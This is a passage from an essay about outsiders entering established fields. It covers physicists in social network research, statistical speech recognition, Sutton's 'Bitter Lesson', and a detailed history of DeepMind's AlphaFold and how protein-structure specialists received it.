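Social network researchers had mixed feelings about this. Phillip Bonacich, a sociologist who had devised one of their standard measures, titled a 2004 article "The Invasion of the Physicists". *Scale-Free Identity* (Lietz, 2016) cites it when describing the resentment many of them felt. The sociologist Linton Freeman mapped the citations among papers on small worlds up to 2003. He reported in *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* (2008) that physicists had published more on the subject in five years than social network researchers had in 45, and that the two groups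 rarely cited each other. Another sociologist, John Scott, checked the library catalogue at a leading physicist's university and reported that it held the journal *Social Networks* and the field's main texts, in messages reproduced in *Isolated social networkers* (Hargittai, 2005).

The sociologists had good reason to complain. In *Disconnected, fragmented, or united*, César Hidalgo traces preferential attachment to a 1922 paper by John Willis and Udny Yule. The economist Herbert Simon developed it in 1955, and Derek de Solla Price applied it to citations in 1976. Watts conceded that Barabási and Albert's model was a special case of Simon's. He also wrote that his work with Strogatz resembled models Anatol Rapoport built in the 1950s. Freeman was more generous than Watts himself, and called the concepts and tools in Watts and Strogatz's paper brand new.

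Most of this seems to have been ignorance rather than theft. Lietz says that Barabási and Albert did not know of their precursors. Barabási had read a great deal, but in mathematics. He had learned there what a network should look like, so he noticed when the web looked different, much as Kuhn said a trained scientist would. Watts and Strogatz had data on similar networks for almost two years but missed the power laws, which Watts later admitted half an hour's work would have revealed. Newcomers may be free of a field's assumptions, but they bring their own, and Watts and Strogatz never looked because they were convinced that such distributions didn't matter.

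Cosma Shalizi (2005), in *Networks and Netwars*, a physicist's blog post on the quarrel, attributes the ignorance to how physicists publish. A physicist finds a neat mathematical model, applies it to a subject he knows only from popular books, and sends the paper to a physics journal. The referees know no more about the subject than he does, so they approve it, and other physicists read it and write similar papers. Nobody who knows the older work sees the paper at any stage. This explains the ignorance better than physics training does, since Price had also trained as a physicist and had read the sociologists.

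The lack of outside checking also let errors through. Barabási and Albert reported a power law in the electricity grid of the western United States, but other researchers soon showed that this was wrong. Physicists cited a study of the internet as evidence that the number of links per router followed a power law. Watts pointed out that the routers in that study had between 2 and 40 links each, far too narrow a range to show one. More than twenty years later, Barabási still gives the router network as an example of a power law. Shalizi called physicists' tendency to "hallucinate power laws" a disgrace.

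He also defended their better work, in which they compared social networks with biological and engineered ones, studied how processes such as epidemics unfold on networks, and improved methods for finding communities within them. In the comments on Hargittai's post, the political scientist Henry Farrell added that social scientists had paid little attention to Simon's work until physicists made the topic fashionable. The total number of papers on networks rose from fewer than 20,000 by 2000 to about 192,000 by 2023, according to Barabási.

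One of the most useful advances came from Mark Newman, a physicist who did read the sociologists. He found betweenness centrality in a standard textbook of social network analysis. It measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Newman used it in a physics journal in 2001, and Freeman records that other physicists took it up the same year and thanked Newman for pointing them to the literature. Newman and Michelle Girvan then adapted it to links. Their method finds communities by repeatedly removing the link that lies on the most shortest paths, and Watts judged its results a striking improvement on the usual method. By 2008, physicists and biologists were citing Freeman's 1977 paper on betweenness far more often than social scientists were.

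The physicists probably did not overturn a paradigm. Lietz analysed 25,760 articles and concluded that they did not, because the field had not yet settled into normal science when they arrived. But he also found that after 1998 the mainstream forgot the sociologists' concepts of position and role, while physicists reinvented centrality and hierarchy.

### Jelinek and the linguists

Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM knew much more about the work it rejected. Jelinek was an engineer who had attended Noam Chomsky's lectures as a student and had considered becoming a linguist. In 1972 he joined IBM to work on speech recognition. Many researchers at the time were writing rules for how sounds form words and words form sentences. Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel, an idea from Claude Shannon's information theory. Given a recorded sound *A*, their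 program looked for the sequence of words *W* that maximised

P(*A* | *W*) × P(*W*).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say them. Suppose that, for one recording, the first factor is 0.012 for "wreck a nice beach" and 0.010 for "recognise speech". If people say "recognise speech" fifty times as often, the product of its two factors is about 42 times as large, so the program chooses it. The group estimated both factors from data. For the second, they used a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it.

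Linguists had a serious objection to such models. Chomsky had argued in 1957 that the probability of a word sequence can't be used to distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A trigram model also misses obvious connections between words. In "the dogs that chased the cat were tired", the verb depends on "dogs", but the model predicts it from only the two preceding words, "the cat". Jelinek's group accepted these faults because a computer could learn a trigram model from text, and its predictions were usually good enough to reduce errors.

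Jelinek, who published an article in 2005 called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists", is famous for a remark, quoted in several versions, that the recogniser improved whenever he fired a linguist. The remark exaggerates his group's break with linguistics. The group stopped trying to write the rules of language by hand, but it still used phonetic descriptions of words and later worked with linguists at Lancaster University who marked up sentences with their grammatical structure.

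The specialists could be just as dismissive. When the IBM group submitted a paper on statistical translation to a computational linguistics conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". Statistical methods went on to dominate speech recognition and translation until deep learning displaced them. Their success settled which approach made fewer errors, but left open Chomsky's question of what speakers know when they know a grammar, which the engineers had never tried to answer.

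### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, drew a general conclusion from cases like this one. His short essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) makes roughly this argument:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers will soon have far more of it than they have now.
2. Building experts' knowledge into a program helps at first, but the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from more computation.
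3. Two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as computation grows.
4. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, these methods eventually beat programs that relied on human knowledge.
5. Researchers should therefore work on methods that can discover things for themselves, and stop building in what people have already discovered.

The first premise explains why capable researchers keep making the same mistake. If the cost of computation halves every two years, the same money buys only 2.8 times as much computation at the end of a three-year project, but 1,024 times as much after twenty years. A method based on expert knowledge can therefore be the better choice for the whole length of a grant and still be outperformed later.

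Sutton's historical examples are less clear-cut than he suggests. In speech recognition, he says statistical methods won a competition that the US Defense Department sponsored in the 1970s. The most successful program, Harpy, searched a large network of possible sentences, but its designers had compiled that network from handwritten grammar and pronunciation rules. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, relied on enormous searches, but grandmasters had helped tune how it judged positions. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, fits his argument much better.

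The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in "A Better Lesson" (2019). He argued that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For example, people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture, and had collected and labelled the training photographs. He also pointed out that Moore's law was slowing and that large models use a lot of energy. He thought researchers should count everything a solution requires, including the human work.

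The machine learning researcher Max Welling made a different objection the same year. Go has exact rules, so a computer can keep generating practice games. He argued that when data are scarce or conditions change, a program needs some human knowledge of how the world works. This limits Sutton's third premise, since more computation may not help a program that has no more data to learn from.

By 2025 people disagreed about which side the essay supported. Many developers of large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, regard these models as its best confirmation. Sutton was less sure, and told Dwarkesh Patel in a September interview that the models use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, answered that training on human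 text gives a model a head start, much as evolution does for animals. Language models have improved quickly since then, increasingly with reinforcement learning added to the training on text, which gives some support to both views.

Sutton argues against building experts' beliefs about chess or grammar into programs. Even if he is right, this doesn't justify newcomers skipping the literature, because the methods he favours, search and learning, have long literatures of their own. Sutton himself co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

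### When ignorance is cheap

Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* makes the general case for outsiders. Specialists become attached to their theories, and psychologists have found that experts can fixate on a familiar solution and miss a better one. The article's best evidence comes from InnoCentive, a website where companies posted 166 research problems between 2001 and 2004. Outsiders solved 30 per cent of them within six months, and solvers were more likely to succeed the further their expertise was from the problem's field.

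That result is impressive, but it came from unusual conditions. The companies posted problems they had not solved, so their specialists' usual methods had probably failed already. Those specialists had also defined each problem, and the companies could check the answers. An outsider who enters a field alone has to define the problem and check the answer without that help.

Much of the article's other evidence is famous successes, such as Einstein in the patent office and Alfred Wegener, the meteorologist who proposed continental drift. Nobody keeps a similar list of outsiders whose theories were wrong. Some of the people who succeeded also knew the old theory very well. The article claims that Copernicus didn't need a thorough understanding of epicycles, the small circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits, but he used them extensively in his own system.

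One of Hargittai's readers gave a more careful defence of reinventing the wheel. He argued that people who start from earlier work tend to continue in the same direction, whereas those who start afresh sometimes find a different way of thinking about the problem. He added that this works best for geniuses, and that more people think they are geniuses than are.

Ignoring a literature does little harm when an independent test quickly shows whether a new method works. Speech recognition had such a test, because anyone can count the words that a program gets wrong. Claims about social networks often had no such test, and some of the mistaken power laws were accepted for years. Ignoring earlier work is also safer when the old results depended on a limit that has since disappeared, such as a shortage of data or computing power. Newcomers may also get the field's knowledge from its data or from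 colleagues who trained in it. AlphaFold's designers, for instance, relied heavily on biologists' earlier work.

Where these conditions don't hold, reading earlier work is usually worth the time. If two weeks of reading have a one-in-ten chance of saving six months of work, they save 2.6 weeks on average, more than they take. People who worry that reading will narrow their thinking can attempt the problem first and search the literature before they publish. They would keep most of the benefit of a fresh start and would still find earlier results, such as Herbert Simon's from 1955.

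AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have a version of this dispute. In a 2021 guide for independent researchers, John Wentworth called the field preparadigmatic, meaning it has no agreed framework to learn. He argued in "Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas" (2022) that newcomers tend to repeat one another's mistakes and take a long time to get past them, which suggests that starting afresh has drawbacks even without an agreed framework. On the other side, Alex Turner argued in "Many Arguments for AI X-Risk Are Wrong" (2024) that some of the field's older theoretical arguments rest on misunderstandings of how training shapes neural networks.

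Both could be right, since a literature can record failed ideas well and still be a poor guide to what to believe. Alignment researchers also lack a measure as simple as a count of wrong words. They can test their methods on existing systems, but a method that works there may fail on more capable systems, so a newcomer who repeats an old mistake may not find out for a long time.

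## How did DeepMind overtake the specialists in protein structure prediction?

Specialists in protein structure prediction have had an independent test of their methods since 1994. In 2018 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, won the hardest category of that test at its first attempt with a program called AlphaFold. Two years later a completely redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, predicted the structures of most of the test proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them.

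### The problem and the test

Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Each chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed with a small enzyme that the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, can determine the shape by itself. In principle, then, a computer could work out the shape from the sequence, which would save a great deal of laboratory work. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021), which describes AlphaFold 2, reports that finding a single structure by experiment can take months or years. Experimenters had solved the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, while databases held billions of sequences.

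Simulating the physical forces in a protein chain, the obvious way to predict its shape, takes too much computation. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, report that such simulations have folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 residues (amino acids in the chain). Trying shapes at random would take about 10⁵² years for a chain of 100 residues, though most simple proteins fold within seconds.

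Around 1990 several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them may have "predicted" structures they already knew. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes how John Moult and other scientists set up CASP to prevent this. Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have just solved or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Research groups send in predictions, and assessors compare these with the real structures without knowing which group made which prediction. For some proteins, predictors can use a related protein of known structure as a template. The hardest category, free modelling, consists of proteins with no such template.

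The main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a prediction matches the experimental structure when a program lays one over the other. If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström (Å) of their true position, P₂ the percentage within 2 Å, and so on, then

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. If 40 per cent of residues are within 1 Å of their true positions, 60 per cent within 2 Å, 80 per cent within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å, the GDT_TS score is their average, 70. The score is only roughly the share of the protein that is right, though people often describe it that way. A prediction that put every residue 1.5 Å from its true position would score 75.

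Lupas and colleagues, who helped assess the 2020 round, give a rough guide to the scores. A score of about 20 is little better than random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the shape is accurate both overall and locally. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct, and above 95, a prediction is as accurate as a model built from experimental data.

### From flat years to deep learning

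Lupas and colleagues say that progress largely stopped between the fifth CASP, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016. In his blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed that year, dates the flat period to roughly the ten years before 2012. The best free-modelling programs of the time used fragment assembly. They made thousands of changes to the chain's shape, one short section at a time, and kept those that improved a score based on known structures.

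The next advance came from data on evolution. Related proteins in different species usually keep the same shape even when their sequences have diverged widely. For example, the attraction between a negatively charged residue and a positively charged one beside it can help hold a protein together. If a mutation reverses one charge, a mutation that reverses the other restores the attraction, so the two positions tend to change together over time. Researchers look for such pairs by lining up thousands of related sequences in a multiple sequence alignment. Positions that coevolve in this way are probably close together in the folded protein, even if they are far apart along the chain.

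Biologists tried this in the 1990s with little success, partly because correlations also arise indirectly. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C tend to change together even if they never meet. From around 2010, several groups used statistical methods that consider all the pairs at once to pick out the direct links. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019), a journal letter based on a blog post, traces these methods to a 1999 paper that tested the idea only in simulations, because too few sequences were available. The alignments often need 100,000 to a million sequences, and databases grew large enough only about a decade later, when DNA sequencing had become cheap.

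Deep learning also reached the field before DeepMind did. In 2016 the computer scientist Jinbo Xu and his group applied a type of network designed for recognising photographs to the table of correlations between residues. The network produced a map of contacts, which are pairs of residues less than 8 Å apart. Because it took the whole table as input, it could use patterns that a pair-by-pair method would miss. AlQuraishi later called this the closest thing the field had to AlexNet's victory in image recognition.

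A contact map treats a pair of amino acids 9 Å apart the same as a pair 20 Å apart. In 2018 Xu's group began to predict distances instead. For each pair, their program, RaptorX, estimated the probability that the distance fell within each of several ranges, such as 10 per cent for 4 to 4.5 Å. It used these probabilities to calculate the mean and variance of the distance, set upper and lower limits from them, and passed the limits to an older program that built the structure. Xu posted the method a few weeks before the 2018 results came out, and some specialists expected him to win.

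### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind seems to have arrived at predicted distances independently of Xu, but made fuller use of them. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, describe the method, which had five steps:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences, aligns them and calculates how strongly each pair of positions coevolves.
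2. A neural network estimates the distance between every pair of residues. It divides the range from 2 to 22 Å into 64 steps and gives each step a probability. DeepMind trained it on about 29,000 protein domains, which are sections of a protein that fold as a unit.
3. The program turns these probabilities into a potential, a score that is low when a shape agrees with the predictions. It fits a smooth curve through the 64 steps, so that even a tiny movement changes the score.
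4. It adds a term for the angles between neighbouring parts of the chain, and another that stops atoms from overlapping. The second comes from Rosetta, the prediction software of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington.
5. It starts from a plausible set of angles, calculates which small changes would lower the score, makes them and repeats. This is gradient descent, and it settles on a shape after a few hundred repetitions. At CASP the program ran the process 5,000 times for each protein and preferred the shape with the lowest score.

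The potential in the third step is

V = −Σ [log P(*dᵢⱼ* | sequence, alignment) − log P(*dᵢⱼ* | length)],

where *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between residues *i* and *j*, and the sum covers all pairs. The second probability is the reference state, which shows how common that distance is in proteins of the same length, whatever their sequence. If the network gives a distance a probability of 20 per cent and the reference state gives it 5 per cent, the pair lowers the score by log 4, or about 1.4. If the network gives it only 1 per cent, the pair raises the score by log 5, or about 1.6.

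Specialists had used reference states for years, but DeepMind was the first to have a network learn one. Senior and colleagues found that accuracy fell only slightly without the learned reference state, although AlQuraishi wrote in his blog post that it evidently had a large effect. Removing the distances reduced accuracy far more, from an average of about 0.64 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

DeepMind entered the 2018 contest with programs that used fragment assembly, like most of its rivals, and adopted gradient descent as a simpler final step partway through because it worked better. AlQuraishi remarked that the habit of feeding predictions into a complicated folding program was so entrenched that hardly anyone, including DeepMind's team, saw it was unnecessary. The newcomers had taken over the field's assumption along with its methods, and dropped it only after testing an alternative.

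AlphaFold 1 achieved high accuracy for 24 of the 43 domains without a close template, compared with 14 for the next best method. In free modelling, the best median GDT_TS rose from about 40 in 2016 to 58.9. But according to Lupas and colleagues, AlphaFold produced the best prediction for only about a third of all the proteins, and Yang Zhang's group at the University of Michigan came first in the template category.

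AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1 had made about 1.8 times the usual progress for one round. By his figures, Zhang's group, which came second in free modelling, had made almost exactly one round's progress. He advised readers to take the estimate with "a mountainful of salt", because he had calculated the normal rate from just three rounds, between 2012 and 2016. He also thought the advance between 2014 and 2016 had been about as large in absolute terms, though it made few headlines.

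AlQuraishi also argued that Xu's and Zhang's groups together knew enough to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. Xu predicted distances but used a fairly simple program to turn them into a structure. Zhang had one of the best folding programs, I-TASSER, but gave it only predicted contacts. The groups were competitors and worked largely in secret, so neither had the other's advantage. AlQuraishi admitted that this was speculative. Before the next CASP, Baker's group provided some support for it by combining predicted distances with Rosetta in a program called trRosetta. It outperformed AlphaFold 1 with a smaller network, although by then Baker's group knew how AlphaFold 1 worked.

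### AlphaFold 2

After the 2018 contest DeepMind tried to improve AlphaFold 1, but decided within about six months that it would never be accurate enough for biologists. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had the team start again. In an interview quoted in *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023), Hassabis recalled that the new system did much worse than the old one for the next six months to a year.

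In AlphaFold 1, the network predicted distances and a separate procedure built the structure. The predicted distances could contradict one another, and the network never learned from errors in the final shape. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that takes the alignment as input and outputs the position of every atom except hydrogen. Training uses errors in those positions to adjust every part of the network. AlQuraishi had already built a system that learned end to end in this way, but it performed poorly at CASP in 2018, partly because it did not use coevolution.

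The first part of AlphaFold 2, the Evoformer, works with two tables, one of aligned sequences and one of information about every pair of residues. In each of its 48 blocks, the network uses each table to update the other. For example, the alignment may suggest that residues A and B are close. If they are, C and D may have to be close too, so the network gives more weight to any sign of this in the alignment. It does this with attention, a technique from machine translation by which a network learns which parts of its input are most relevant to each other. It also considers residues in threes, because the distances between them have to be consistent. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart.

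The second part, the structure module, treats each residue as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly moves and turns them until they form the protein. At this stage it does not force neighbouring residues to stay joined, so it can correct one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. Its calculations also give the same result whichever way the protein is facing, so the network doesn't have to learn each orientation separately. AlphaFold 2 then feeds its results back to the beginning and repeats the process. It makes four passes through 48 blocks, refining its prediction 192 times.

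DeepMind had relatively few known structures to train on, so it made more training data. It used one trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences and kept the high-confidence predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch on a mixture of these and the experimental structures, which improved accuracy considerably.

DeepMind revealed few of these details at the 2020 conference, so specialists had to guess, and the 2021 paper corrected some of their guesses. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi correctly noted that the system used raw alignments and learned end to end. But he thought it probably turned predicted distances into a rough shape and refined this with an SE(3)-equivariant transformer, a type of network that needs a lot of computation. The residues instead start from a single point, and the structure module uses a simpler form of attention.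 He also thought that accuracy hardly depended on the number of related sequences, but Jumper and colleagues report that it drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 sequences.

It was also unclear why each prediction seemed to need 5 to 40 graphics processors (GPUs) for hours or days. DeepMind later found that it could skip the step of running the network several times on different samples of the alignment. Without this step, the network takes about a minute on one GPU for a protein of 384 residues.

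### The results in 2020

AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4 over all categories and 87 in free modelling. AlQuraishi counted it as the best method on 88 of 97 targets. Its median error in backbone position was 0.96 Å, compared with 2.8 Å for the next best group. The assessors judged that year's proteins to be the hardest set yet, and the other groups had to predict the same ones, so easy proteins can't explain these results.

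The results were so good that one assessor wondered whether the anonymous group had cheated. To check, Lupas and his colleagues used X-ray data from a membrane protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost ten years, so nobody could have looked up the answer. Starting from AlphaFold 2's prediction, they solved the structure easily.

Specialists had not expected anything like this so soon. In 2018 AlQuraishi wrote that, if the trend continued, predictions might get the overall shape right, with an average score of about 85, in roughly four or five years. He later recalled that he had not expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the late 2020s. Even after he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed that its median score was about 80. His 2018 forecast was much closer for the other groups. He expected a typical error of about 4 Å by 2022, and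 the second-best group in 2020 was roughly on course for that.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) reports that accuracy for single proteins improved slightly between the 2020 and 2022 contests and hardly at all between 2022 and 2024, probably because the best predictions already agree with experiments about as well as they can.

### How far the team were outsiders

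AlQuraishi described DeepMind in 2018 as "a complete outsider to the field". The company was best known for its game-playing programs and had started working on proteins only in 2016. Hassabis was also an outsider. He had studied computer science, designed video games and taken a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience, and had first heard about protein folding from biology students he knew at Cambridge.

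John Jumper had worked on proteins for about ten years when he took charge of AlphaFold 2 in July 2018, though he had finished his doctorate only the year before. He had studied physics and mathematics, and in 2008 he joined D. E. Shaw Research, a New York company that was designing special computers to simulate proteins. After three years there, he went to the University of Chicago, where he earned a doctorate in chemistry and developed machine learning methods for predicting protein structure that needed less computation. He joined DeepMind in 2017.

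Some of their colleagues had even more experience in the field. David Jones, a professor at University College London who co-authored the AlphaFold 1 paper, had published on protein structure prediction since the early 1990s. He had written one of the first fragment assembly programs and developed one of the first successful methods for inferring contacts from coevolution. Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper, had developed software for searching and grouping huge numbers of protein sequences.

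AlQuraishi put the 2018 team at about ten people, whose expertise was primarily but "certainly not exclusively" in machine learning. AlphaFold was therefore the work of an outside organisation that had recruited insiders. Jumper fits Kuhn's description of an innovator who is early in his career and has concentrated on the field's central problem, but unlike Dalton, he had not trained in another field.

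### What they took and what they discarded

Unlike the physicists who began studying social networks, DeepMind's team knew the earlier work well and cited it. DeepMind trained both versions of AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 structures by 2020, and both used software from academic groups to find related sequences. *CASP14* (2020), a blog post by a doctoral student in Oxford's protein informatics group, estimates that taxpayers had spent several orders of magnitude more on this groundwork than DeepMind spent on AlphaFold.

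The table shows how DeepMind used the field's main resources and methods in each version.

| | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein Data Bank | Main training data | Main training data |
| Alignments of related sequences | Used, mostly in summary form | Used directly |
| Coevolution statistics | Calculated in advance | Discarded; the network finds its own patterns |
| Predicted distances | Basis of the potential | Only an extra exercise in training |
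| Reference state | Learned by a small network | Discarded with the potential |
| Templates | Not used | Used where available |
| Fragment assembly | Used at first, then largely replaced | Not used |
| Physics-based software | Prevents overlapping atoms | Tidies the finished structure |

AlphaFold 2 discarded much more than AlphaFold 1 did, but it still depended on coevolution. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, the average score fell by 6.1 points. Removing only one lowered it by less than a point, because the two overlap.

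AlphaFold 2 only partly supports Sutton's advice in "The Bitter Lesson" to stop building human knowledge into programs. Lupas and colleagues suggest that end-to-end training succeeded partly because it eliminated human bias. The network learned to form hydrogen bonds, for example, without being given a rule for them. But its designers also built in the geometry of three-dimensional space and the rigid shape of each residue's backbone, which they say helped it learn more efficiently from limited data.

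### Explanations for DeepMind's success

Computing power explains DeepMind's lead in 2020 better than its lead in 2018. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 1's network on eight GPUs in about five days, which a well-funded university group could have afforded. It trained AlphaFold 2 for about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's own processors, which DeepMind considered roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 GPUs. Baker's and Zhang's groups said they had used about four GPUs for a couple of weeks. By that estimate, DeepMind used the equivalent of 25 to 50 times as many GPUs, not counting the computing it spent on designs it tried and rejected. Money can't be the whole explanation. Large drug companies had plenty of it and good reason to want the structures, yet AlQuraishi complained that they had spent virtually nothing on the problem.

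AlQuraishi put much of the blame on how the field shared its results. Academic groups tended to keep their discoveries secret until each CASP was over, so they learned from each other only every two years and often rediscovered the same things. Machine learning researchers typically share results every few months, and DeepMind's team could talk every day. This plausibly explains why nobody combined Xu's and Zhang's methods before 2018, but it explains the 2020 result much less well. DeepMind had described AlphaFold 1 in enough detail for many groups to reproduce it, and the leading groups had adopted its main ideas by the 2020 contest, but DeepMind's lead grew much larger.

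The organisation of the team probably mattered more by then. AlQuraishi pointed out that DeepMind's experienced professionals worked together for years with few administrative duties. University laboratories rely on students and postdocs, who soon leave and need publications under their own names. DeepMind's summary of AlphaFold 2 for the 2020 contest listed 18 people as joint first authors, which would do little for most of their careers in academia. A team like this can also persist through setbacks more easily. A doctoral student whose new system did worse than the old one for most of a year would have found it hard to carry on.

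DeepMind also chose a suitable problem. Bouatta and colleagues note that protein structure prediction resembled the games DeepMind had worked on, because both had a vast number of possibilities, a clear score and a lot of data. The specialists had supplied both the score and the data, so DeepMind, like the solvers on InnoCentive, did not have to define the problem.

Experts disagree about how much of DeepMind's success came from new ideas. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from simple ideas, such as using the whole distribution of distances, and half from the engineering of the network. The Oxford student wrote in *AlphaFold 2 is here* (2021) that he had hoped the AlphaFold 2 paper would contain some powerful insight about proteins but found mainly superb engineering. His view partly fits the tests by Jumper and colleagues, who removed one component at a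 time and found that many mechanisms contributed to the accuracy.

But ideas and engineering are hard to separate here, because the team had to build and test each idea to find out whether it worked. After hearing DeepMind's outline at the 2020 conference, Baker's group tried various combinations of its main ideas and built a program called RoseTTAFold. They published it in July 2021, within days of DeepMind's own paper, and its accuracy approached that of AlphaFold 2. A university laboratory could therefore come close in well under a year once it knew which ideas to try. DeepMind's resources probably helped most before that, when nobody knew which designs would work and the team could test a great many.

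## How did biologists receive AlphaFold, and did the change follow Kuhn's pattern?

DeepMind's first win in 2018 upset many specialists in structure prediction. Two years later most of them agreed that AlphaFold 2 had solved their main problem. Scientists in other fields were less sure, and people still disagree about exactly what it solved. There was hardly any struggle inside the field, though Kuhn's account suggests there should have been a long one.

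### How the specialists reacted

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi wrote that he thought many academics at the 2018 conference, himself included, had gone through three phases. At first they feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them all with some brilliant insight. Then they were relieved to find that its ideas were close to what most of the field was already thinking. Finally they belittled the result slightly, calling it incremental and crediting the resources of Alphabet, Google's parent company. That was only partly fair, since training AlphaFold 1's network took little computing power, not counting the designs that DeepMind tried and dropped.

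The specialists worried mainly about their own future. AlQuraishi wrote of "existential angst", and noted the irony that people who had bet their careers on making crystallographers obsolete now feared becoming obsolete themselves. He thought junior researchers would have to consider moving to industry or to another problem. Laboratories run by life scientists responded to the first AlphaFold by hiring more computer scientists, according to a working paper by Gabriel Cavalli cited in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026).

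In 2020, by contrast, the organisers of CASP declared the problem solved for single protein chains, and AlQuraishi's impression in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* was that most attendees agreed. He found the specialists more united than anyone else, even though they had the most to lose because AlphaFold 2 made parts of their research obsolete. Judging by Twitter, reactions became more mixed the further people's work was from structure prediction.

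This is one participant's impression, but there is a plausible reason for it. Some doubters on social media suspected that AlphaFold was overfitted, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely to predict new ones accurately. Specialists knew how hard the organisers had worked to find proteins unlike the known ones, and they could see how badly other programs did on the same proteins.

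Other witnesses remember an atmosphere of shock and denial, according to Hill and Stein, who draw on Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* (2024). Any denial can't have lasted long among the leading groups, since Baker's laboratory was soon building its own version. AlQuraishi did not doubt the result. His sharpest complaint was that DeepMind had fallen short of academic standards by revealing so little about its method.

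### The dispute over "solved"

AlQuraishi listed at least five problems that people call "protein folding": predicting the structure of one domain, of a whole protein, or of a complex of several proteins; predicting the different shapes that one protein can take; and predicting the steps by which a chain folds. He argued that AlphaFold 2 had solved structure prediction for whole single proteins. Given a list of related sequences, it could predict the structure to within 3 or 4 Å more than 90 per cent of the time, if the protein did not need another protein or molecule to hold its shape. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70, two for proteins that may have no well-defined shape and three for chains that belong to a complex.

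Many critics object that AlphaFold does not explain folding. *And the winner is…Alphafold!* (Hocquet, Wieber and Carrier, 2025) calls AlphaFold's accuracy amazing but says that calling a fifty-year-old problem solved may be an exaggeration, because AlphaFold predicts the final structure and not the mechanism that produces it. Four structural biologists, including the Nobel laureate Richard Henderson, had published a letter in *Science* in 2022 titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved".

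AlQuraishi had conceded the point about mechanism in 2020, when he called the process of folding a completely different problem that might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve. He and Hocquet and colleagues therefore agree about what AlphaFold can do, and disagree mainly about terminology.

DeepMind has used the word "solved" loosely. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues write in *AlphaFold* (2025), a fifth-anniversary article, that AlphaFold 2 solved "the protein structure prediction problem", which is defensible for single chains. They also write that scientists had struggled for half a century to predict how proteins fold until the team "cracked the code". Many readers would take this to mean that DeepMind had discovered how folding works.

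Structural biologists have also questioned the details of the predictions. Hill and Stein summarise a 2024 study in which Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. About 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence were meaningfully out of place. Terwilliger's group also pointed out that AlphaFold typically predicts a protein's default shape, whereas biologists often need to know its shape when it binds a drug or another protein.

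AlQuraishi had already replied to such objections. Someone on Twitter had asked to hear about AlphaFold again when its error reached 0.2 Å, but AlQuraishi thought many questions in biology need an accuracy of only 3 or 4 Å. He added that experimental structures are an imperfect standard, because a crystal is not a good model of the inside of a cell. A biologist who wants to guess a protein's function from its general shape can use a prediction with an error of 3 Å, but AlQuraishi acknowledged that a chemist designing a drug often can't.

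Later contests have supported his claim about single proteins. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, which covers the 2024 round, calls the prediction of single-domain folds nearly solved and reports that predictors did not miss a single fold. Progress on other prediction problems has been uneven. According to CASP (2026), accuracy for protein complexes rose greatly in 2022, but the 2024 results suggest a plateau. Deep learning still does badly on immune complexes, such as an antibody bound to its target, and often falls short of experimental accuracy for proteins bound to small drug-like molecules. For RNA and DNA, it was usually no better than older methods in 2024, and both approaches failed badly when no similar structure was known.

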